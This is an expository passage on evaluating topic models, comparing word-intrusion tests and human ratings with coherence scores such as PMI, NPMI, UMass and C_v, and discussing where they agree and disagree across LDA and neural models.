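Individual topics varied much more than the averages. One topic from the 50-topic LDA model of the *Times* has the top words "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting", and workers found its intruder easily. Another has the top words "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis", and 87.5% of the workers chose "taxis" as the word that didn't belong.

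But "taxis" was one of the topic's own top five words, not the intruder, so at most one worker can have found the real intruder, and the topic's model precision was at most 0.125. The 87.5% measures how strongly the workers agreed that the model was wrong. An author who wanted an attractive table could have hidden "taxis" from readers by printing only the first four words under the heading "politics".

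Agreement also varied by document. Workers agreed closely with the 50-topic LDA model about the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but hardly at all about the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce. Such an article has no obvious short list of topics, so the disagreement may be due to the document as much as to the model.

The researchers also looked for properties of the words that might explain the scores. Topics whose words have many dictionary senses tended to have lower model precision, with a rank correlation of −0.235 on a scale from −1 to 1. A standard measure of how similar the words are in meaning, based on a lexical database, had a correlation of only 0.109 with model precision, so it would have been a poor replacement for the workers' judgements.

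### Reasons for caution

The eighteen fitted models come from only three kinds of model and two collections, so each trend line has just three points, for 50, 100 and 150 topics. In the table, likelihood rose every time the number of topics did. The slopes therefore can't separate the effect of higher likelihood from the effect of having more topics, and the researchers suggest that topics become less useful to people as they become more fine-grained. Comparing CTM and LDA at the same number of topics avoids this problem, so it is better evidence than the slopes.

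Chang and colleagues point out a weakness in that comparison. CTM finds correlated topics, so the intruder may come from a topic closely related to the one being tested. For example, people will struggle to spot "judge", taken from a topic about courts, among words from a topic about policing, even if both topics are clear. The test itself could therefore account for some of CTM's poor performance, but the study doesn't measure how much.

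Topic log odds may put CTM at a further disadvantage. If a worker wrongly picks a topic whose share of the document is 0.15, the answer contributes −1.1 when the true intruder's share is 0.05, but the same mistake contributes −5.7 when that share is 0.0005. The researchers fitted LDA and pLSI with a smoothing setting that keeps shares from becoming extremely small, and CTM has no equivalent setting. Its lower scores could partly reflect smaller shares rather than worse human answers. Model precision doesn't have this problem, because it only counts correct answers.

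Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* that eight workers give too little *statistical power*, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. They calculate that a study needs at least fifteen workers per topic for a 90% chance of detecting differences between models at the usual level of significance.

A topic's score is noisy when it rests on only eight answers. Suppose 80% of workers would find a topic's intruder. In a random sample of eight, the chance that five or fewer find it, for a score of 0.625 or lower, is still about one in five. Averaging over 50 topics removes much of this noise. If every topic were like this one, the standard error of a model's average (the typical size of its random error) would be about 0.02. But the models' averages are also close together, and the study compares them with boxplots and trend lines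 rather than significance tests, so small differences between models and the exact slopes deserve little weight.

Later papers differ in how strongly they state the result. Hoyle and colleagues write that perplexity "negatively correlates" with human evaluations, while *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) reports only a low correlation. Chang and colleagues themselves call the traditional measures negatively correlated with topic quality in their discussion, but in their abstract they write only that models with better likelihood "may infer less semantically meaningful topics".

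The experiment gives good reason not to use likelihood as a substitute for human judgement, since the model that usually predicted best did worst on both collections when people judged its topics. It is much weaker evidence that better prediction generally makes topics harder to interpret, so poor prediction is no reason to expect a new topic model to be more interpretable.

*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) still uses word intrusion to compare 18 models, but with four top words alongside the intruder instead of five. This raises the score expected from guessing from 17% to 20%, so precision figures from different versions of the task aren't directly comparable.

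The 2009 result also isn't evidence against coherence scores, because the study didn't test any. Likelihood measures how well a whole model fits documents, whereas a coherence score rates an individual topic. *Sparse Stochastic Inference for Latent Dirichlet allocation* (2012) notes this difference and reports both. Chang and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that someone might build a computational substitute for human judgements, and researchers soon devised coherence scores for that purpose.

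## How do coherence scores work, and why were they trusted?

Coherence scores are based on the idea that words about the same subject tend to occur near each other. "Moon" and "planet", unlike "moon" and "legislation", appear in the same passages more often than they would by chance. A computer can count how often a topic's top words occur together in ordinary writing, and if they often do, a reader will probably see a common subject in them.

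### From counts to a score

A researcher takes the topic's top words, usually five or ten, and chooses a *reference corpus*, the text in which to count them. This can be the documents the model describes or something larger, such as all of Wikipedia. She slides a window of, say, ten words along the text, one word at a time, and records what share of the windows contain each word and each pair of words. She treats these shares as probabilities, uses them to score every pair (45 pairs for ten words), and averages the scores.

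The simplest pair score is *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that a window contains both words. If the words are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) × p(b) and PMI is zero. If they occur together more often than they would if independent, PMI is positive.

PMI is biased towards rare words. Two words that never appear apart have a PMI of −log p, where p is the probability of either word appearing, so their score grows as they get rarer. *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) lists several topics from Wikipedia articles that people gave the top rating. The topic "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor" had a PMI score of 0.61, rescaled to between 0 and 1, but "city, county, district, population, town" had only 0.34. "City" is about twenty times as common in the reference corpus as "cell".

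*Normalised* PMI (NPMI), which Bouma introduced in 2009, reduces this bias by dividing PMI by the highest value it could take for a pair that occurs together that often:

NPMI(a, b) = PMI(a, b) / −log p(a, b)

The result ranges from −1 for words that never occur together to 1 for words that always occur together, with 0 for independent words. The same two topics had rescaled NPMI scores of 0.59 and 0.52.

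### What a high NPMI means

Suppose two common words each appear in 1% of windows, and both appear in 0.1%. That is ten times as often as chance would produce:

PMI = ln(0.001 / (0.01 × 0.01)) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30

NPMI = 2.30 / −ln(0.001) = 2.30 / 6.91 ≈ 0.33

Now take two rare words that each have probability 0.00001, with a joint probability of 0.000008:

PMI = ln(0.000008 / (0.00001 × 0.00001)) = ln 80,000 ≈ 11.29

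NPMI = 11.29 / −ln(0.000008) = 11.29 / 11.74 ≈ 0.96

A window that contains one of the common words has a 10% chance of containing the other, which is high for two words in a topic about music. For the rare words the chance is 80%, as it might be for the two parts of an unusual name. The highest scores therefore go to rare words that almost always appear together, whether or not people find them easier to interpret.

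Rarity also raises the score by itself. If the rare words had only a 10% chance of appearing together, like the common ones, their NPMI would still be 0.67, twice as high. Their PMI would be four times as high, so normalising reduces rare words' advantage but doesn't remove it.

Real topics show the same pattern. Hoyle and colleagues computed the NPMI of topics from two models of Wikipedia articles. An LDA topic with the top words "album, band, music, song, released" scored 0.285, and a neural model's topic with the top words "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae" scored 0.456. Both lists have a clear subject, but most readers will recognise the first more easily.

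The way programs handle word pairs that never occur together also favours rare words. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so programs add a tiny constant, usually 10⁻¹², to the joint probability. Lim and Lauw (2024), in *Aligning Human and Computational Coherence Evaluations*, describe the effects of this constant as underestimated. With the probabilities used above, two common words that never occur together score −0.67 and two rare ones −0.17, although both pairs should score −1. A list of unrelated rare words is therefore penalised much less than a list of unrelated common ones.

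### UMass and C_v

Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, proposed a score that needs no outside text. It counts whole documents in the collection that the topic model describes:

UMass = Σ log [ (D(a, b) + 1) / D(b) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of top words, with *b* as the higher-ranked word. D(b) is the number of documents containing *b*, and D(a, b) is the number containing both. Each term is the logarithm of the share of *b*'s documents that also contain *a*, apart from the added 1, which prevents a logarithm of zero.

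One of their topics, from a collection of biomedical abstracts, mixes words about ageing with words about blood. "Aging" occurs in 487 documents, and a little over 50 of those also contain "lifespan", so this pair contributes about −2.2. No document contains both "aging" and "globin", a blood protein, so that pair contributes ln(1/487), or −6.2. The whole topic scores −357.2, while a topic about student training programmes scores −167.1. UMass scores are normally negative, and a value closer to zero means more coherence, so the second topic is better. Longer word lists have more pairs and therefore lower totals, so these sums are comparable only between lists of the same length.

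*C_v* comes from Röder, Both and Hinneburg (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Topic Coherence Measures*. It compares the company that words keep, in these steps:

1. Slide a window of 110 words over the reference corpus and estimate the probabilities.
2. For each top word, list its NPMI with every top word, including itself. This list is the word's profile.
3. Add the profiles together to get a profile for the topic.
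4. Compute the cosine between each word's profile and the topic's profile. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
5. Average the cosines.

Röder and colleagues give the example of two competing car brands. Texts seldom mention both, so their NPMI may be low. But both brands occur with "road" and "speed", so their profiles are similar, and C_v can detect a connection that a direct count would miss.

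C_v values are easy to misread because unrelated words would get a C_v of roughly 0.3, while an NPMI of 0.3 is respectable. If ten words are independent of one another, each has an NPMI of 1 with itself and 0 with the rest, which makes each cosine 1/√10, or about 0.32. When Röder and colleagues scored 200 topics from Wikipedia, the five lowest had C_v values between 0.27 and 0.35, including one that begins "mark, paul, heart, take, read, harrison".

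### The first tests against people

In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) fitted LDA to 55,000 news articles and 12,000 books and randomly selected 237 of the resulting topics. Nine people rated every topic from 1 ("useless") to 3 ("useful"). They were asked to consider whether a topic was meaningful and easy to label, and whether they could imagine using it to search for documents on a subject.

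The researchers compared these ratings with fifteen automatic methods, which used a database of word meanings, Wikipedia or Google searches. PMI, with a ten-word window over Wikipedia, was the most consistent. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.77 on both collections using the mean of the pair scores, and 0.78 for news and 0.74 for books using the median. Individual raters had average correlations of 0.79 and 0.82 with the median of the other raters, so PMI scores matched the group's ratings nearly as well as one person's ratings did. Because one person's ratings are noisy, this is a lower standard than matching them as well as a second group's ratings would.

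PMI did well on both news and books, so luck is unlikely to explain its success, although with fifteen methods compared, one could have come first by chance. Counting topic words in the titles of Google's search results gave the best correlation on news, 0.80, but only 0.51 on books.

Mimno and colleagues worked with two experts from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke. The experts chose 148 topics in their own field from a 500-topic model and judged 90 of them good, 21 intermediate and 37 bad. When a good topic was compared with a randomly chosen intermediate or bad one, the good topic had the better UMass score 87% of the time. The figure was 64% for PMI and 79% for topic size alone, measured by how many words of text the model assigned to the topic. The experts had judged eighteen of the twenty topics with the best UMass scores good, but only one of the twenty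 with the worst.

UMass can also help detect "chained" topics, which word intrusion, the usual human test, sometimes misses. In a chained topic, one shared word links two subjects, as "acids" links "fatty" and "nucleic". One such topic joined cannabinoids to CXCR4, an otherwise unrelated protein, through the word "receptors". Eight out of ten additional experts spotted the intruder, "virus", so this bad topic passed the test. UMass penalises chained topics because words from the two subjects rarely appear in the same document.

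The researchers then built a topic model designed to produce higher UMass scores and tested whether the scores still matched expert judgement. They mixed its topics with ordinary LDA topics and had the experts judge 200 of them without knowing which model each came from. UMass still separated bad topics from the rest, with success rates of 83% for the new model and 80% for LDA. Average coherence had clearly risen, but the share of topics the experts judged bad fell only from 16.5% to 13.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

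### Whole models and single topics

Hoyle and colleagues trace NPMI's status as the standard score to the study by Lau and colleagues, who reused the topics and answers from the 2009 word-intrusion experiment. That experiment had about 900 topics for each of its two collections. Lau and colleagues added about eight new ratings per topic, on a three-point scale.

They computed two kinds of correlation. At the *topic level*, each topic is one data point. At the *model level*, they first averaged the scores and the human judgements over all the topics of a model, which left nine data points per collection. These are the correlations for NPMI with a reference corpus of the same kind as the modelled text:

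| Human judgement | Collection | Model level | Topic level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Wikipedia | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Ratings | *New York Times* | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Word intrusion | Wikipedia | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Word intrusion | *New York Times* | 0.87 | 0.63 |

The model-level figures are higher because averaging cancels errors that vary from topic to topic. Suppose that, in both the scores and the ratings, 60% of the variation between topics reflects real quality and 40% is unrelated error. The topic-level correlation is then 0.60. Suppose also that 10 of the 60 points come from some models being better than others overall, and the other 50 from differences between topics within a model. If each model has 100 topics, averaging shrinks the error from 40 points to 0.4 and the differences within models from 50 to 0.5, but it leaves the 10 points between models untouched. The model-level correlation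 becomes

(10 + 0.5) / (10 + 0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.96,

although the score is no better than before at judging any one topic.

Averaging doesn't cancel an error that all of a model's topics share. On the Wikipedia topics, plain PMI correlated with the ratings at 0.53 at the topic level and only 0.49 at the model level. A likely reason is that PMI favours rare words. If one model tends to produce topics with more common words, most of its topics get PMI scores that are too low, so the model's average is also too low.

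The model-level correlations also rest on only nine models, so a measured correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.98. Even that range assumes the nine are independent, when they are three kinds of model in three sizes. The topic-level figures are much more precise, but they describe a weaker relationship. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.64 means that in about 72% of pairs of topics, the one with the higher score also has the higher rating. Someone who uses NPMI to decide which topics to delete will make many mistakes.

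Lau and colleagues conclude that the best scores match human performance on ratings but fall slightly short of it on word intrusion. But they measured human performance differently for the two tasks. For ratings, they compared each rater with the average of the others and found a correlation of about 0.63. For word intrusion, they collected extra answers and compared two halves of the panel, each with about ten people, which gave a correlation of about 0.75. Ten people's averaged answers are harder to match than one person's rating, so the different benchmarks may explain some of the apparent difference between the tasks.

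### The search for a better score

Röder and colleagues noticed that all these scores consist of interchangeable parts: how to divide the top words into pairs or groups, how to estimate probabilities, how to score each pair, and how to combine the results. They tried 237,912 combinations and settings on six sets of topics with human ratings. C_v came out best. These are average topic-level correlations across the six sets, with Wikipedia as the reference corpus:

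| Score | Average correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| C_v | 0.73 |
| NPMI | 0.65 |
| PMI | 0.60 |
| UMass | 0.36 |

UMass does far worse here than in the study by Mimno and colleagues, where it easily beat PMI. The use of Wikipedia can't fully explain this, since UMass also did worse than PMI when Röder and colleagues counted words in the original collections, including one of biomedical articles. The studies also differed in the length of the word lists, the raters and how they counted co-occurrence for PMI. Any of these differences could matter, so a score's success in one study may not hold under other settings.

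C_v won a search through 237,912 candidates, so part of its lead may be luck. To check, the researchers recalculated the averages, leaving out one set of topics at a time. C_v or a close variant won every time, so its lead doesn't depend on any single set. But this wasn't a test on new data, because they had also used the remaining sets to pick the winner. C_v's correlation also ranged from 0.54 for topics about films to 0.86 for topics from internet discussion groups.

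C_v is still in use. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* uses it for philosophy of science articles because it is "supposed to correlate well with human judgments". But DICE Research's *Palmetto*, a program for computing coherence scores, grew out of Röder and colleagues' work, and its online demonstration recommends against using C_v because of "known issues".

### Where the results apply

Researchers had good reasons to adopt these scores. Several groups had found that the scores agreed substantially with human judgements, and they are quick to compute. Röder and colleagues needed about six minutes to compute NPMI for 100 topics against the whole of Wikipedia, and 14 seconds for UMass.

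The studies best support using average NPMI to rank models like the ones they tested, namely LDA and its close relatives fitted to English news or encyclopedia articles, with counts from a large collection of similar text. The evidence for specialised text is more limited. In 2011, biomedical experts validated UMass on text from their own field, but PMI did poorly there.

How well a coherence score matches human ratings also depends on its settings. For most sets of topics, Röder and colleagues got higher correlations when they computed the scores from Wikipedia than from the collection that produced the topics. On the discussion-group topics, NPMI's correlation with the ratings was 0.78 with Wikipedia and 0.49 with the original messages. According to Hoyle and colleagues, several later papers compute NPMI with a window as large as the whole document, a setting nobody had checked against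 human judgements.

They also warn against extrapolation. In Lau and colleagues' study, a higher average NPMI went with better ratings, but one neural topic model from 2020 reached NPMI values much higher than those in the study. Nobody had shown that the relationship continues at such values, and later experiments with neural models gave reason to doubt it.

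## When do coherence scores and human judgements of topics disagree?

The evidence for coherence scores came from LDA and closely related models. From about 2016, researchers turned to *neural topic models*, in which a neural network compresses each document into a set of topic shares and is trained to rebuild the document's word counts from them. Papers on these models usually reported better coherence scores than LDA's. Hoyle and colleagues tested whether people also found the topics easier to interpret.

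### Forty papers and no human judges

They first surveyed forty papers that each introduced a neural topic model, mentioned interpretability and compared the new topics with an earlier model's. All forty claimed more coherent topics, but none supported the claim with a systematic human evaluation.

Of the 36 papers that reported a coherence score, 26 used NPMI, but only ten stated which reference corpus they had counted words in. Six referred readers to the work of Lau and colleagues and its accompanying program. That reference doesn't identify the corpus, because the article suggests a large corpus from the same source as the modelled text, while the program uses Wikipedia by default.

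Only five of the forty papers tuned the settings of every model they compared. Tuning the new model while leaving the old one on its default settings gives the new one an unfair advantage. Only eleven papers repeated their runs or tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

### What people made of the winning model

For their own experiment, Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models. *Dirichlet-VAE* (D-VAE) resembles LDA but doesn't require a topic's word weights to be probabilities. The *Embedded Topic Model* (ETM) builds its topics from word vectors. They fitted all three to 28,500 Wikipedia articles and 273,000 *New York Times* articles. They tried 164 combinations of settings for each model. For each model and collection, they kept the version with the highest NPMI, which had 50 topics.

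At least fifteen online workers judged each topic. In the word-intrusion task, they saw five of the topic's top ten words and an intruder. In the rating task, they saw all ten words and said whether these were "not very", "somewhat" or "very" related. In both tasks, they also said whether they knew the words.

By NPMI, D-VAE was clearly the best model and LDA was second. The workers' answers gave no such clear winner: D-VAE did better on intrusion and LDA did better on ratings. Rahimi, Mimno and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics*, reanalysed the *Times* topics and give these averages:

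| Measure | LDA | D-VAE | ETM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| C_v | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Intrusion accuracy | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Rating (1 to 3) | 2.66 | 2.48 | 2.38 |

(The original study puts all its average ratings between 2.5 and 2.8, so the two analyses must have handled the ratings slightly differently.)

An author who printed only the first two rows could claim a large improvement over LDA, but a reader who saw all four would more likely conclude that people find D-VAE and LDA about equally interpretable. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes that outcome similarly: neural models can reach high NPMI, but people can't meaningfully tell their topics from LDA's.

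### Agreement on single topics

Scores and people didn't part completely. These are the rank correlations between each topic's score and its average human result, for two choices of reference corpus:

| Human task | Modelled collection | NPMI, counts from Wikipedia | NPMI, counts from the *Times* | C_v, counts from Wikipedia | C_v, counts from the *Times* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | *Times* | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
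| Intrusion | Wikipedia | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Ratings | *Times* | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Ratings | Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Every correlation is positive and statistically significant, so topics with higher scores tend to make more sense to people. But all are lower than the 0.56 to 0.74 that Lau and colleagues had found for NPMI. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, correlations between 0.27 and 0.48 mean that people prefer the higher-scoring topic in about 59% to 67% of pairs.

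Noisy human answers can't easily explain this, because the workers agreed with one another quite well. The average correlation between one worker's scores and the mean of the others' was 0.75.

It is less clear that the neural models cause the disagreement. The correlations pool the topics of all three models, so they don't show whether the scores work worse on neural topics than on LDA's. Hoyle and colleagues had also kept only the versions of the models with the highest NPMI. That may have removed many of the worst topics, and a correlation usually shrinks when the topics vary less in quality.

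### How often does a score pick a false winner?

Researchers mostly use coherence scores to decide which of two models is better. Hoyle and colleagues estimated how often this decision would be wrong by simulating it:

1. Draw two separate sets of 50 topics at random from a collection's 150, and treat them as the output of two models.
2. Test whether one set has a significantly higher average coherence score.
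3. Run a matching test on the workers' answers, resampled to allow for random variation.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times.

A *false discovery* occurs when one set of topics scores significantly better than another on the automatic measure but has no meaningful advantage in human judgements. The researchers treated two sets as equal in human judgements if they differed by less than 0.05 in intrusion accuracy or 0.11 in average rating, roughly the effect of 2.5 bad topics out of 50.

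Depending on the task, the collection and the reference corpus, 31% to 48% of NPMI's wins were false, meaning that the winner was not better by human judgement. C_v did somewhat better, with 19% to 45% false wins.

People also saw differences that the scores did not detect. In 47% to 78% of the cases where NPMI showed no significant difference between two sets, the workers' answers showed one. For C_v, the range was 26% to 49%.

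These rates don't carry over directly to published comparisons. Both sets in the simulation come from the same pool, so they rarely differ much in quality. If one model were much worse than the other, a significant win would be right more often. But a new model is often only slightly better than the last one, if at all, and for such comparisons the simulation is a reasonable guide.

### Philosophers of science judge eighteen models

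Online workers don't normally use topic models. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) reports a test with better-informed judges. The test used 16,917 articles from eight philosophy of science journals, and the judges were ten undergraduates with training in the subject, five for each of two tasks.

The study compares six methods:

- LDA.
- *Non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) splits a table of word weights per document into two smaller tables, one for topics and one for documents.
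- CFMF groups documents by their weighted word counts and then picks the words that best characterise each group.
- CFMF-emb does the same, but groups documents by vectors from a language model.
- BERTopic also groups documents by such vectors. It then ranks words by how typical they are of a group compared with the rest.
- Top2Vec places words and documents in one vector space, looks for clusters of documents and takes the words nearest to each cluster's centre.

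With about 10, 25 and 50 topics for each method, this makes 18 models. For word intrusion, the students saw a topic's top four words and an intruder, 330 times in all. C_v and the students ranked the methods very differently:

| Method | C_v at the three sizes | Rank by C_v | Intrusion accuracy | Rank by intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top2Vec | 0.72–0.80 | 1 | 0.693 | 6 |
| CFMF | 0.69–0.72 | 2 | 0.796 | 5 |
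| CFMF-emb | 0.67–0.70 | 3 | between 0.796 and 0.900 | 2 |
| NMF | 0.59–0.67 | 4 | between 0.796 and 0.900 | 3 |
| BERTopic | 0.52–0.62 | 5 | 0.900 | 1 |
| LDA | 0.47–0.55 | 6 | between 0.796 and 0.900 | 4 |

Six methods make fifteen pairs, and in only four of them did the method with the higher C_v also have the higher intrusion accuracy.

Increasing the number of topics also tended to raise C_v but lower the students' accuracy. BERTopic's C_v rose from 0.52 with ten topics to 0.62 with 54, while the students' accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.82. For CFMF-emb, the same increase raised C_v from 0.67 to 0.70 and lowered accuracy from 0.90 to 0.75. LDA was an exception, since the students did better with its 54 topics than with its ten.

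Six methods are too few to show that higher C_v generally goes with lower intrusion accuracy. If the two were unrelated, a split at least as lopsided as four pairs out of fifteen, in either direction, would still occur about one time in four. Each method's accuracy comes from about 55 topics. If accuracy varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error is about 0.08 either way, which is too wide to rank the middle four methods. But the gap of 0.207 between BERTopic and Top2Vec is large enough to take seriously.

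The researchers checked whether differences in intruder difficulty could explain that gap. Accuracy fell slightly as the intruder's meaning got closer to that of the topic's words (a correlation of −0.145). But Top2Vec seems to have had relatively easy intruders and still came last, and correcting for difficulty did not change the order of the methods.

The study's design may have widened the disagreement. C_v covered each topic's top ten words, but the students saw only four, so a topic whose first few words fit together and whose later ones didn't would do badly on C_v and well with the students. The researchers also computed C_v from the philosophy articles. They suspect that a score based only on specialised text misses general knowledge that the students have, and Röder and colleagues had usually found that scores agreed better with human judgements when the word counts came from Wikipedia.

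### Rare and specialist words

D-VAE produces many topics made of the rare words that raise coherence scores. In the 2021 experiment, workers said they knew the words about 70% of the time for D-VAE and over 90% of the time for LDA and ETM. Workers were less likely to say they knew a topic's words when its coherence score was higher (a correlation of −0.29).

Coherence scores and human judgements can disagree when judges don't know the words in a coherent topic. For example, the fungus topic that begins "spore, basidia" had a high coherence score, but many of the judges couldn't tell that it was coherent. People who knew the words gave it an average rating of 2.6, and people who didn't gave it 2.1.

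This disagreement arises partly because some judges don't know the words in a topic, where a specialist would agree with the score. When Hoyle and colleagues left out the answers of people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's results improved on both tasks. The correlations between human results and NPMI computed from Wikipedia counts also rose, from 0.36–0.48 to 0.39–0.59. Unfamiliar words don't explain all of the disagreement, because at least 16% of models' significant wins on the scores were still false.

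### Related words that seldom meet

NPMI can also be low for topics that people find coherent. One D-VAE topic from the *Times* has the top words "medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients". It is clearly about help paying for health care, and 96% of the workers found its intruder, but its NPMI was only 0.13. The Wikipedia topic "continental_army, expedition, militia, frigate, musket" had an NPMI of 0.11 and a perfect average rating of 3.00.

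Hoyle and colleagues suggest that such words are related but may not often occur within ten words of each other. An article on the American Revolutionary War can describe muskets in one paragraph and frigates in another. A reader knows both belong to the same war, but a ten-word window will rarely contain both words.

C_v should be less affected by this because it uses a longer window and compares words indirectly. It usually had fewer false discoveries than NPMI in the simulation, but its correlations with human judgements were no better overall.

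### Topics that make sense only in their collection

An LDA topic from the *Times* begins "bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market, listed, kitchen, broker". Its NPMI was high, at 0.30, but only 23% of workers found the intruder, little better than guessing. The newspaper prints property listings that give the number of bedrooms and the yearly taxes, but "taxes" looks out of place among rooms to anyone who doesn't know this. Another topic, "condolences, mourns, mourn, board_of_directors, heartfelt", comes from death notices in which a company's board expresses its sympathy, and again only 23% of workers found the intruder.

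The first of these lists is an excellent topic for someone who wants to separate property listings from news. The score is high because the words occur together in the collection, but people who don't know the collection can't see why.

But a collection can also contain useless patterns. Rahimi and colleagues tested six kinds of model on 20 Newsgroups, a standard set of internet discussion posts, and Top2Vec's C_v of 0.785 was the highest. The topic with the highest C_v of all, 0.995, was "dsl, geb, cadre, shameful, jxp". These are fragments of one person's email signature, which occurs 82 times in the collection. They almost always appear together, so their score is nearly perfect.

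This may partly explain why Top2Vec did poorly with the philosophy students. It picks words by their closeness to a cluster's centre, and fragments of repeated text can be very close to a centre without being informative. The 2026 study prints none of its Top2Vec topics, so this is a guess.

In the *Times* data, the three topics with the highest C_v were near-copies of one another, made of abbreviations from tables of company results, such as "inc, 9mo, earns, otc, qtr, rev". One such topic might be useful to an investor, but the other two would add little.

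### Scores above the tested range

A score that separates bad topics from good ones may not show which of two good topics is clearer. LDA and D-VAE both found a topic about storms in the Wikipedia articles. LDA's was "tropical, storm, hurricane, cyclone, depression", with an NPMI of 0.394. D-VAE's was "tropical, landfall, cyclone, utc, weakening", with a higher NPMI of 0.446, but few readers would call it clearer. It leaves out "storm" and "hurricane" and includes "utc", the abbreviation for the world's standard time, which meteorologists use in reports.

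The averages for the *Times* topics fit this explanation. From ETM to LDA, NPMI rises by 0.04, intrusion accuracy by 0.07 and the average rating by 0.28. From LDA to D-VAE, NPMI rises by 0.10, but accuracy rises by only 0.03 and the rating falls by 0.18. NPMI seems to track human judgement up to roughly LDA's level but to predict it poorly above that. Three models are too few to establish this pattern, but they make it risky to apply the findings of the older validation studies to higher scores.

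### Optimising the score

These weaknesses matter more when researchers build models to score well. Hoyle and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Ding, Nallapati and Xiang (2018), in *Coherence-Aware Neural Topic Modeling*, wanted a neural topic model to learn coherent topics directly. It is hard to train a network on NPMI, which comes from looking up counts in a large corpus, because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the network's weights. They therefore used a stand-in, the similarity between the vectors of a topic's words, and trained the network to maximise

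fit to the documents + λ × similarity of each topic's words,

where λ sets how much the similarity counts. With 50 topics on 20 Newsgroups, average NPMI rose from 0.18 to 0.28. Perplexity, the usual measure of fit, hardly changed.

They had checked the stand-in against existing human ratings of 300 topics, and it matched those ratings about as well as NPMI did. But they didn't ask anyone to judge the new model's topics. Their paper is one of the forty in the 2021 survey.

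On a larger collection of *Times* articles, training noticeably improved the stand-in for NPMI that it targeted, but NPMI itself barely changed. Ding and colleagues suspect that names are the reason, since they make up about 58,000 of the 140,000 words in that vocabulary. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, and the researchers noticed it because they could compute both scores. To discover a similar gap between NPMI and human judgement, they would have to ask people.

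In *Diversity-Aware Coherence Loss for Improving Neural Topic Models*, Li, González-Pizarro and colleagues (2023) used NPMI itself in training. They computed the NPMI of every pair of words in advance, then penalised the network more for giving weight to a word whose average NPMI with the topic's top words was low. On 20 Newsgroups, this raised their best model's NPMI from 0.101 to 0.146, but the topics shared more of their top words. The researchers then increased the penalty for words already used in other topics, which reduced the repetition and raised NPMI slightly further, to 0.148.

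They measured coherence with NPMI and a similar score based on word vectors, and left user studies for later. Their experiments show that the training method works as intended, but are poor evidence that people would prefer the topics, because the main test measures almost exactly what the network was trained to increase.

A researcher can also optimise a score without training on it, by fitting many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. If 164 versions had equally good topics and their scores differed only by random error, the best would still score about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. Hoyle and colleagues selected their models this way because it is common practice, so their results apply to models chosen by this procedure, and we can't tell from them how people would have judged D-VAE if its settings had been chosen by a different rule.

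There is little direct evidence that optimising for a coherence score makes topics worse. The 2021 experiment had no comparison group of models chosen without NPMI. In the closest earlier test, Mimno and colleagues' model raised UMass coherence but left the share of topics that experts judged bad almost unchanged. These studies support the more modest conclusion that when a model is optimised for a score, a higher score is weak evidence of how people will judge its topics.

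### Where scores and people agree

Coherence scores and human judgements disagree most at the top of the rankings and often agree at the bottom. ETM came last on the *Times* articles by NPMI, by C_v and in the workers' results on both tasks. The LDA topic "people, editor, time, world, good" had one of the five lowest C_v values of the 150 *Times* topics and also the lowest combined human result. This agreement reasonably supports using a coherence score to find topics that need a closer look, although some low-scoring topics, like the one on health care, are clear.

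The 2026 study also found some agreement on a different property, *topic diversity*, the share of distinct words among all the topics' top words. A value of 1 means that no two topics share a top word. To test whether people also see the topics as distinct, the researchers invented a task called *topic word mixing*, in which a student sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or two. Half of the sets hold one topic's top eight words, and the other half combine the top four words from each of two topics. The researchers chose these two topics from the most similar pairs so that the task isn't trivial.

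Top2Vec had the highest diversity, between 0.98 and 1.00, and the best result on this task, 0.800 on a scale where 1 is perfect. BERTopic had the lowest average diversity and came last on the task. The rankings of the other models match less closely. CFMF-emb was fourth on diversity but second on the task, at 0.746. The students' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.27, compared with 0.69 on word intrusion, so the task is hard even for people who know the field.

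## Which human judgement should count, and can a language model stand in for it?

Which model scores better can depend on how people are asked to judge its topics. In the 2021 experiment by Hoyle and colleagues, D-VAE did better than LDA on word intrusion but worse on ratings. Rating a list requires seeing how its words are related, while finding an intruder only requires noticing that one word is unlike the others. Someone who recognises few of the words in the fungus topic that begins "spore, basidia" might give the list a low rating and still pick out "kitchen" as the intruder.

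The results also depend on more than the topic. Workers gave the fungus topic lower ratings when they didn't know its words, and an intruder close in meaning to a topic's words is harder to spot however clear the topic is. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* therefore recommends considering this closeness when building intrusion tasks for specialised fields. The study's intruders were already about as common as the topic's own words, so that the students couldn't spot them by their rarity.

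Ratings and word intrusion also test only the word list, whereas people who use topic models usually care about the documents too.

### Labelling tweets about Australian politics

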